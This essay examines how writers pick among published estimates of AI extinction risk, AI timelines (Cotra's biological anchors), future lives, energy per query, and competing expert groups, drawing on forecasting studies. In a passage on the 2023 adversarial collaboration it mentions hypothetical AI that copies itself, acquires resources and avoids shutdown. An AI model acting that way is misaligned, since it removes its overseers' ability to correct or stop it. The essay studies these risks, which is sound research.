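The average of a list depends heavily on who is on it. The estimates from Shendruk's five people have a mean of 39% and a median of 10%, using the bottom of each range and counting Altman's "above 0%" as zero. SupposeLeCun, at 0.01%, and the investor Marc Andreessen, at 0%, replaced Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The mean would fall to 4% and the median to 0.01%. Both lists consist of well-known people whose views are on the record.

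The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* handles some of these problems better. It shows ranges as ranges, and it groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, which shows some of the reasoning behind their numbers. It also marks people who build or fund AI systems as having a conflict of interest, but not people who sell books about extinction or run organisations that depend on donors' fear of it, who may have a conflict too.

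### Campaigns and lawsuits

Within a day of Hubinger's comments, the British politician Darren Jones cited them in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. A treaty might be a good idea whether the risk is 10% or 0.5%, so the letter's argument does not necessarily depend on Hubinger being right. The figure is useful to campaigners mainly because it came from someone inside the industry.

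In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Lawyers normally quote the most damaging things the other side has said, and the companies' lawyers can reply with lower estimates. The warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew about a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is, since a chief executive has no more data about extinction than anyone else.

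### Comparisons and zeros

Sceptics often express their view as a comparison, which list-makers then have to turn into a number. LeCun's "less than 0.01%" started as a comparison with asteroids. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next hundred years. A list-maker using that figure would have written "less than 0.0001%" for LeCun, a hundred times lower.

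LeCun's newer comparison, with nuclear war, is even less precise. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Like LeCun, they thought AI was the less likely cause, but their figure for it was over 200 times the 0.01% on the lists. LeCun said "a lot less likely", which suggests a figure below 2% but not how far below.

The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in a room moves to one corner and suffocates the person inside. An ordinary room holds over 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. The chance that they are all in the same half of the room, let alone one corner, is a decimal with more than 10²⁵ zeros after the point. Nobody could have evidence for that much confidence about the future of a technology. Booch presumably meant only that the idea is absurd, and lists of estimates reasonably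 give his figure as about 0%. But a sceptic who objects to Yampolskiy's 99.999999% as false precision should object to Booch's comparison too.

People can also have a financial reason to prefer low figures. Andreessen, who gave the 0% figure, co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A writer who quotes him should mention that, just as a writer who quotes Hendrycks should mention the Center for AI Safety.

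These cases don't show whether worried or sceptical writers are more selective about the estimates they quote. They drew attention during coverage of an alarming statement, which prompted writers to quote alarming figures. Measuring the difference would require a random sample of articles about AI risk, each checked in the same way. Even that would miss some selection by sceptics, because a sceptic can dismiss the fear as silly without citing a number.

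### Several answers from one forecasting site

A writer can find support for very different conclusions on Metaculus alone. Its users once gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100. A separate series of questions implied a 12% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by the same date. When Metaculus gave more weight to users with better records, the same series implied less than 4%. All three figures covered every cause, including AI.

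The first two figures differ by a factor of 40, but both could be right if only one in 40 disasters that killed 95% of people went on to kill the rest. That is possible, because a few scattered groups of survivors would be enough to prevent extinction. A more mundane explanation is that people answered the questions separately and did not check that their answers were consistent.

The scoring also rewards low answers, because points only matter if humanity survives, and in that case the people who said 0% score best. A user who cares only about points should therefore answer close to zero whatever the real risk is. Some forecasters have joked about doing so.

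Writers on either side can cite "forecasters" in support. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while Metaculus questions implied a risk from AI of about 2–2.5%. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, since AI could take control without killing most people. Readers can't tell this if a writer reports only that "top forecasters" say 25%, or that "thousands of forecasters" say 2%.

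### People who decline to give a number

Gold refuses to give a probability because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters have no special knowledge to base such numbers on. People who hold this view would contradict themselves by giving an estimate, even a very low one. People who are worried about AI can have the same doubts and still give an estimate, as Hinton does, because a rough number helps them convey how serious they think the danger is.

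An average can include only the people who answer. Entering the others as 0% would be wrong, because someone who says the probability is unknowable has not said it is zero. Leaving them out raises the average if most of them think the danger is small. The median on the list of 39 people is 10%, using the bottom of each range. It would take 26 more people who privately think the risk is below 1% to bring the median below 1%. That is a small number compared with the thousands of AI researchers who have never published a p(doom), but nobody knows how many of them hold that view.

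## Selection among estimates of computing needs, future lives and energy use

Arguments about AI risk depend on numbers other than p(doom). How urgent the problem is depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive, and how much to spend on reducing the risk depends on how many lives are at stake. Environmental objections to AI depend on how much electricity and water it uses. Published estimates of all these quantities vary widely, so writers can pick from them too.

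### The biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetical operations), with how much a developer could afford in each future year. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, known as the "biological anchors", mostly by analogy with the human brain and its evolution.

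| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
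| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, learning from weeks or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report, gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's spreadsheet.

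The highest median among the anchors is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress (better methods that need less computation), and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In the post releasing the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media.

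### Did Cotra choose inputs to reach a plausible date?

Yudkowsky thought Cotra's 2020 report had started from its date, a median of about 2050, rather than deriving it from the estimates. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, cites the writer Charles Platt's half-joking law that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy explains that its model includes a guess about algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" made the answer come out at thirty years.

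Yudkowsky also rejects the anchors themselves. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks the amount of computation a brain needs is no better a guide, because they use computation differently too.

In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review, Alexander was also uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, about when everyone else expected powerful AI. Part of the explanation is that methods with very different estimates of the computation required can still give fairly similar dates. If the computation available to developers grows 3.6-fold a year, each extra order of magnitude takes 1.8 years to reach, so a ten-trillion-fold difference in the requirement changes the date by about 23 years.

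For the same reason, choosing different anchors doesn't change the date much. Alexander changed the weights to suit his own views, cut the share of national income that anyone would spend on training, and replaced several growth rates. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, though his changes to the growth rates partly cancelled out. Another forecaster who adjusted every parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came before the parameters. He answered that playing with the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

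Defenders of the report replied that Yudkowsky had misread its purpose. They argued that if developers could build transformative AI by brute force in 2050, someone might find a method that needs less computing sooner, so the calculation works best as a rough upper limit on the date. They also pointed out that past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely, and that people who used the report reached medians from under 15 to 40 years. That range counters the charge that the method always gives thirty years, but it also shows how much the result depends on the user's judgement.

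In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, objected to its "ecumenical" approach, which gives weight to anchors that contradict one another. It is normal to assign probabilities to competing explanations when only one can be true, but whether to give the evolution anchor 10% or 1% is purely a matter of judgement.

None of this shows that Cotra tuned the model deliberately. Cotra published the spreadsheet, which made it easy for critics to find out which inputs mattered. Someone trying to hide a choice would be unlikely to do that, but unconscious tuning is harder to rule out.

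### How the forecast looks from 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in early 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, with five years of data on the growth rates. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and computing prices, but had expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Effective computation (the raw amount multiplied by gains in efficiency) had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 50,000.

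Cotra had admitted to doing "very little research" on algorithmic progress. The main source was a single study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that progress towards transformative AI would be harder. But even a 16-month halving time implies progress of only about 68% a year, so this adjustment explains only part of the error.

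John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, and its median moved from 2043 to about 2030. A rough calculation gives a similar date, 2031. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and at 10.7-fold growth a year, reaching 10³⁴, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, takes about 11 years.

Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the overall estimate. Most of the argument in 2021 and 2022 had been about jellyfish, genomes and nematode worms, while the input with the largest effect on the estimate got much less attention. The inputs that most affect a model's output are therefore the best place to start when checking whether someone has tuned it, and they may not be the strangest ones.

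Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late, and by 2022 Cotra's own median had moved to 2040. But Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to overtake deep learning, the method behind current systems. By Alexander's account, deep learning instead improved faster than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky was still criticizing Cotra's timeline in December 2025, when he used it as his example in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* to argue that badly reasoned timelines had controlled how money was spent.

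Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but the LEAP experts' 2026 answers about AGI still pointed to a date after 2050. A writer who wants a distant date can therefore find one from a reputable source.

### How many future lives?

If AI killed everyone, people who might have lived later would never exist. Philosophers who think this loss matters have tried to estimate how many such people there could be. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. The same paper gives 10⁵² lives for a civilisation that spreads through the reachable universe and runs human minds on computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the number for such a civilisation at 10⁵⁸.

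*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses three estimates of the expected number of future lives: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate is roughly what we would get if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted as long as a typical mammal species. Toby Newberry's technical report *How Many Lives Does the Future Hold?* (2021) covers the question at more length and counts "human-life-equivalents", so that the same total can include people and digital minds. The number of future lives depends mostly on whether humanity settles space and whether digital minds count.

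The lowest and highest of these figures are 44 orders of magnitude apart, a far wider spread than in any survey of p(doom). The choice of figure matters because writers multiply it by a small reduction in risk. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The table applies that assumption to several counts.

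| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 1 billion | $1 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 10 trillion | a hundredth of a cent |
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 10¹⁹ | a hundred-millionth of a cent |

Greaves and MacAskill assume that saving a life with anti-malaria bed nets costs about $4,000. If only people now alive are counted, bed nets are about three times as good a use of the money as AI safety. With any of the three estimates of future lives, AI safety is at least 4,000 times as good a use of it as bed nets. The programme and its effect on the risk are the same in every row, so the difference in results comes entirely from the number of lives counted.

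A large enough count of future lives also makes p(doom) nearly irrelevant. If we count only people now alive, the $10 billion programme discussed earlier breaks even at a risk of about one in 80,000. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, it breaks even at one in ten billion billion. Hardly any sceptic gives an estimate that low, and nobody could defend one with evidence or show that a programme lowers such a tiny risk instead of raising it slightly.

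### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that these calculations contain mistakes that inflate the result by many orders of magnitude. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* he starts with the difference between surviving this century and surviving for a billion years. Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Over a billion years, a cut that small is harder to achieve than it sounds, because to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for the present century, one in six, is about 90,000 times as high.

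Thorstad's second objection concerns the dangers that remain after this century. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about five centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, a gain of one century, or about ten billion lives if ten billion people live in each century. The gain is the same for any constant risk, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove now but a shorter expected future to save. Thorstad develops this point in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). The point is a problem for people who think humanity is in great and lasting danger, since they can't also assume that it will flourish for millions of years.

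On those assumptions, the $1 billion programme in the table would save about 600,000 lives at roughly $1,700 each. That is still more cost-effective than bed nets, but only by a factor of about two, and a modest error in the programme's assumed effect could reverse the result.

The third mistake is to treat the number of people a planet or galaxy could support as a forecast of how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and people may not want to fill the available space.

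The usual reply to the second objection is that the danger may be temporary. On this view, which Ord shares, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", and the risk will fall sharply if people learn to control the technologies that threaten them. Even a small chance of this makes the expected number of descendants very large. If there is a 1% chance that humanity becomes safe enough to have 10²⁴ descendants, the expected number is still 10²². Reducing it to ten billion would require putting the chance at one in 100 trillion, which seems far too confident.

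Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall extremely low and stay there for a very long time, and that the usual reasons for expecting safety, such as settling other planets, don't support so large a drop. He may be right that such a lasting drop is unlikely, but the reply requires only a small probability of it. People can reasonably disagree about that probability by many orders of magnitude, so the argument replaces one number that a writer can choose with another.

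Some philosophers avoid the problem by refusing to base decisions on tiny probabilities of vast benefits, and others deny that it is a loss when a possible person is never born. Extinction would still matter on either view, because it would kill everyone alive.

### Counting only people now alive

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes the case without counting future people. After winning the Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers, an earlier medallist, to advise his new institute. Gowers agreed despite being unsure how worried to be. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

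The calculation uses a thousandth of the world's population, or eight million lives, so a reader can check it without any view about the next billion years. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $32 billion. A reader who cares about future generations can add them, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

The estimate of eight million lives saved still depends on p(doom). It requires the 0.1% to mean 0.1 percentage points, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were right, mathematicians would have to remove about a quarter of the entire risk, and if the risk were one in a million, a cut of that size would be impossible. If the 0.1% instead means a thousandth of the existing risk, the cut saves about 800,000 lives at a risk of 10% and about 30,000 at 0.38%. These results differ by a factor of 26, which is large but far smaller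 than the differences that result from the choice of a future population.

### Energy and water per query

One estimate of a chatbot's energy use is unusual in this subject because there is a count of how often the press repeated it. Many articles have reported that a request to ChatGPT takes about 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the claim to its sources. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. A researcher applied that ratio to a figure of 0.3 Wh per search from a 2009 Google blog post and published the result in October 2023.

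Neither input was a measurement of ChatGPT. Hennessy had no connection with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and the figure for searches was already 14 years old. Hennessy was also talking about cost, which includes much more than electricity.

To see how far the 3 Wh estimate had spread, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and examined 100 articles published by April 11, 2025. They recorded whether each article included that estimate, a different one, or a warning about uncertainty.

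| What the article did | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| Gave another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22% |
| Gave only overall figures for data centres | 11% |
| Covered other topics, such as more efficient models | 8% |
| Called for transparency or caution | 5% |

The first two groups, 75% of the articles, repeated an estimate without mentioning its uncertainty, and some did not give its source. The researchers suspect that many of the 22% also started from 3 Wh and converted it into light bulbs or households. The sample is limited because one search phrase will favour articles about energy that contain a striking number. The count does not show why journalists chose the figure, but many probably repeated the only number they could find, since OpenAI had published no figure.

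Later figures were much lower. In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the popular figure and the same as Google's old figure for a search. In August 2025 Google reported, from measurements in its own data centres, that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water.

Writers can still find support for 3 Wh. Luccioni and colleagues list test results of about 3.4 Wh per query for one large open model, Command-R Plus, counting only the graphics chips. The lowest figure on their list is 0.00006 Wh, for a tiny model that picks answers out of a text, so accurate figures for "an AI query" can differ by nearly five orders of magnitude. Google's median also favours Google, because it leaves out images and video and does not reflect the heaviest users. Epoch AI put a query with a very long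 document attached at around 40 Wh.

The estimates for water differ even more. A 2023 study, *Making AI Less “Thirsty”*, estimated that GPT-3 consumed a half-litre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. That is roughly 40 to 190 times Google's figure. Part of the gap comes from newer hardware and models. Another part arises because the 2023 study included the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, whereas Google counted only the water that cools its data centres. A critic and a defender of AI can each quote a published number without saying which water it covers.

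Selection from a range is clearer in estimates for training. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from training several language systems. The smallest figure was 26 pounds of carbon dioxide. The largest was 626,155 pounds, which is about 24,000 times as much and roughly what five cars emit in their lifetimes. The largest figure came from an unusual automated search for the best model design. A table with the "five cars" comparison spread on social media and then in the press, and many people took it as the footprint of training any AI model. Nine of the 100 articles in the 2025 count still repeated the five-car figure.

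The "five cars" figure from 2019 was far too high to describe ordinary AI training at the time, but it now underestimates emissions from the largest training runs. Meta reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 models, over 40 times as much.

Promoters of AI also favour a particular estimate. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group claimed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the firm repeated the claim. News articles and research papers cited it, although Luccioni and colleagues found no detailed calculation behind it, only a reference to the firm's experience with clients.

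### What could settle each number

A company can settle the energy figure for a model by metering its own computers and stating what it counted, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) names ten companies that disclose none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Google is one of them, although it has published figures for prompts. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) still describes such transparency as a low priority for many AI companies.

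Events since 2020 have tested parts of Cotra's forecast, and within five years they showed that its growth rates were wrong. Nobody can compare the anchors with the computation that transformative AI needs until someone builds it. Even then, the first developer to succeed may use more computation than the minimum, or a method that none of the anchors describes.

No one can measure the number of future lives, and waiting won't settle it. If people still exist in a million years, they will be able to rule out the smallest estimates, but they won't know whether the final total will be 10²⁴ or 10⁵⁸.

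## Deciding whose estimates count

A writer can say that experts put the risk from AI at 0.38% by citing superforecasters, 3% by citing the AI specialists in the XPT, 5% by citing published AI researchers, or 25% by citing people who lead work on AI safety. All four groups can reasonably be called experts, so choosing a group also means choosing an estimate. This is harder to notice than choosing a number directly, because the writer seems to be discussing credentials.

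### The case for and against each group

AI researchers know how the systems work, and a survey of thousands of them can average out individual quirks. But Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are not known to be especially good at forecasting. They treat the large effects of question wording as evidence against the accuracy of the answers, and recommend using the answers alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts. The risk of extinction also depends on things that researchers don't learn by building better models, such as how governments would react to early accidents. Researchers' careers also depend on AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it.

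AI safety specialists have spent the most time on the question, but most of them started out worried, and they have a personal stake. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a 2023 study argued that safety specialists, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the specialists' estimates, but we can't work out from it how far to lower them, if at all.

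Superforecasters have the best record on scored questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* prefers their estimates to the domain experts', partly because of the XPT's reciprocal-scoring results and partly because the "scant evidence" on track records favoured superforecasters. In one study of development programmes, superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges that contained the results. This case is weaker for extinction by 2100, which is a very different kind of question. The average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters stayed open for only 214 days, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

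Company leaders see unreleased models and internal test results before almost anyone else. They also have more money at stake than any other group, which could bias their estimates in either direction. A low estimate may keep regulators away, while a high one makes the product sound powerful and may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. People usually give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, but it is hard to tell which of a chief executive's statements do.

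The public has no special knowledge, and its answers depend heavily on the format of the question. But the public would bear the consequences of a disaster, which is a good reason to ask people how much risk they would accept. That is a different question from how large the risk is.

### What tests of accuracy have found

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

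Individual forecasters with either kind of expertise failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation either.

On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what actually happened.

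| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

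The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Which group a writer prefers will therefore depend on which field the writer uses to compare them. AI questions are more relevant to AI risk, but anyone who makes that argument should also make it when the results favour the other side.

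FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore don't support claims that the best forecasters think AI is safe or that they think it is dangerous.

This test had little chance of finding a relationship, because participants' accuracy didn't vary much and there were only 38 questions. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If a worried person and a sceptic give the same forecast for 2024, what happens that year can't show whose forecast for 2100 is more reliable.

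A newer test involved a much more worried group. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, only 38% of researchers answered a similar question with a chance of at least 10%.

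| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
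| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, which is some evidence against dismissing worried people as fantasists. But the survey was open to anyone, had no comparison group of sceptics, and covered only one year. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference was not statistically significant.

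### What a missed forecast implies about extinction

The Olympiad result favours the experts as guides to AI progress. They gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who started with no preference between the groups should now favour the experts by odds of 3.7 to 1. The four AI results aren't independent, because they mostly reflect a single surprise, which was how quickly language models improved. Multiplying the ratios for all four gives odds of about 65 to 1, which is therefore far too strong.

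An outcome with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in every 43 such forecasts, so one miss doesn't show that a forecaster is incompetent. The experts missed too, since they thought the gold-level result was very unlikely.

To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, a forecaster has to judge how soon very powerful AI will arrive, whether it will have dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how people will respond. The Olympiad result bears mainly on the first question. A superforecaster who expected progress to be too slow should probably raise their estimate for 2100, because earlier arrival leaves more years in which something can go wrong. But tripling the median superforecaster's 0.38% would give 1.1%, still well below the experts' 3%.

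Faster progress can also lead to a stronger response. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, shortly before FRI began a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the study, and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than expected.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

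Neither side persuaded the other much in the XPT. Critics suggested that participants had lost interest as the tournament went on, or that none of them could argue well for AI risk. FRI therefore designed its follow-up with 22 people as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to learn why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other specialists whom FRI expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31.

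Participants debated on a forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, and at these meetings each had to summarise the other's views. They and the organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might change people's minds, most with deadlines of 2030 or earlier. FRI picked 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened.

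The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, even though each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly well in a final survey.

Beliefs often change little in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave complicated answers.

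The 20% and 0.12% figures are also poor evidence of what experts and superforecasters think in general. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so a writer who quotes "experts, 20%; superforecasters, 0.12%" is reporting how FRI selected participants as much as what the study found. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

#### What the two sides disagreed about

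The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair, called Blake and Yael in the study, started 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found those abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would stay near 0.2%, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaged over both possibilities, the gap would narrow by only about a point.

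Most of the disagreement was about what happens later. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics thought that developing robots, adopting the technology and automating a long list of leftover tasks would take time and delay the effects of very capable AI. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

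The two groups' estimates were closer when FRI broadened its definition of disaster to include large falls in population and well-being. The medians for 2100 were then 35% and 7.6%, a factor of about five apart. Disagreement about whether anyone would survive doesn't by itself explain the gap, because the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were 32% and 1%.

These differences came from different ideas about evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI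 would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

The concerned and sceptical participants also disagreed about whose opinion mattered. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered much less to the concerned group. Participants probably meant that a change of mind among people they trusted would be a sign of good new evidence, not that they would simply copy their peers. Quoting superforecasters to a safety researcher, or the reverse, is therefore unlikely to persuade either of them.

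### Fixing the rule before looking at the numbers

Since the tests don't identify one best group, a writer who combines estimates has to use judgement. The safest way is to write down which groups to include, why, and how much weight each will get before looking up their estimates. These written choices should also cover people who belong to two groups, since some safety specialists have strong forecasting records. The writer should then publish each group's result separately, whatever the combined figure is.

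The example below applies three rules to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the XPT AI experts' 3% and the safety leaders' 25%. It combines the estimates with a weighted average, the simplest method.

| Rule | Superforecasters | AI experts | Safety leaders | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group counts equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Only groups from the tournament whose accuracy FRI tested count | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.7% |
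| Groups that have studied AI risk more count for more | 10% | 30% | 60% | 15.9% |

Depending on the rule, the headline could be "Risk from AI is about one in ten", "Risk from AI is under 2%" or "Risk from AI is about one in six", and a careful person could defend any of the three rules. The weight given to the safety leaders matters most, because their estimates account for 88% of the equal-weights result. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the superforecasters to the safety leaders raises the combined estimate by about 2.5 percentage points.

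None of the three combined figures is the probability of a single event, because the safety leaders answered a broader question than the XPT's and answered it more than three years later. The three separate medians, each given with its question and date, are more informative than any combined figure.

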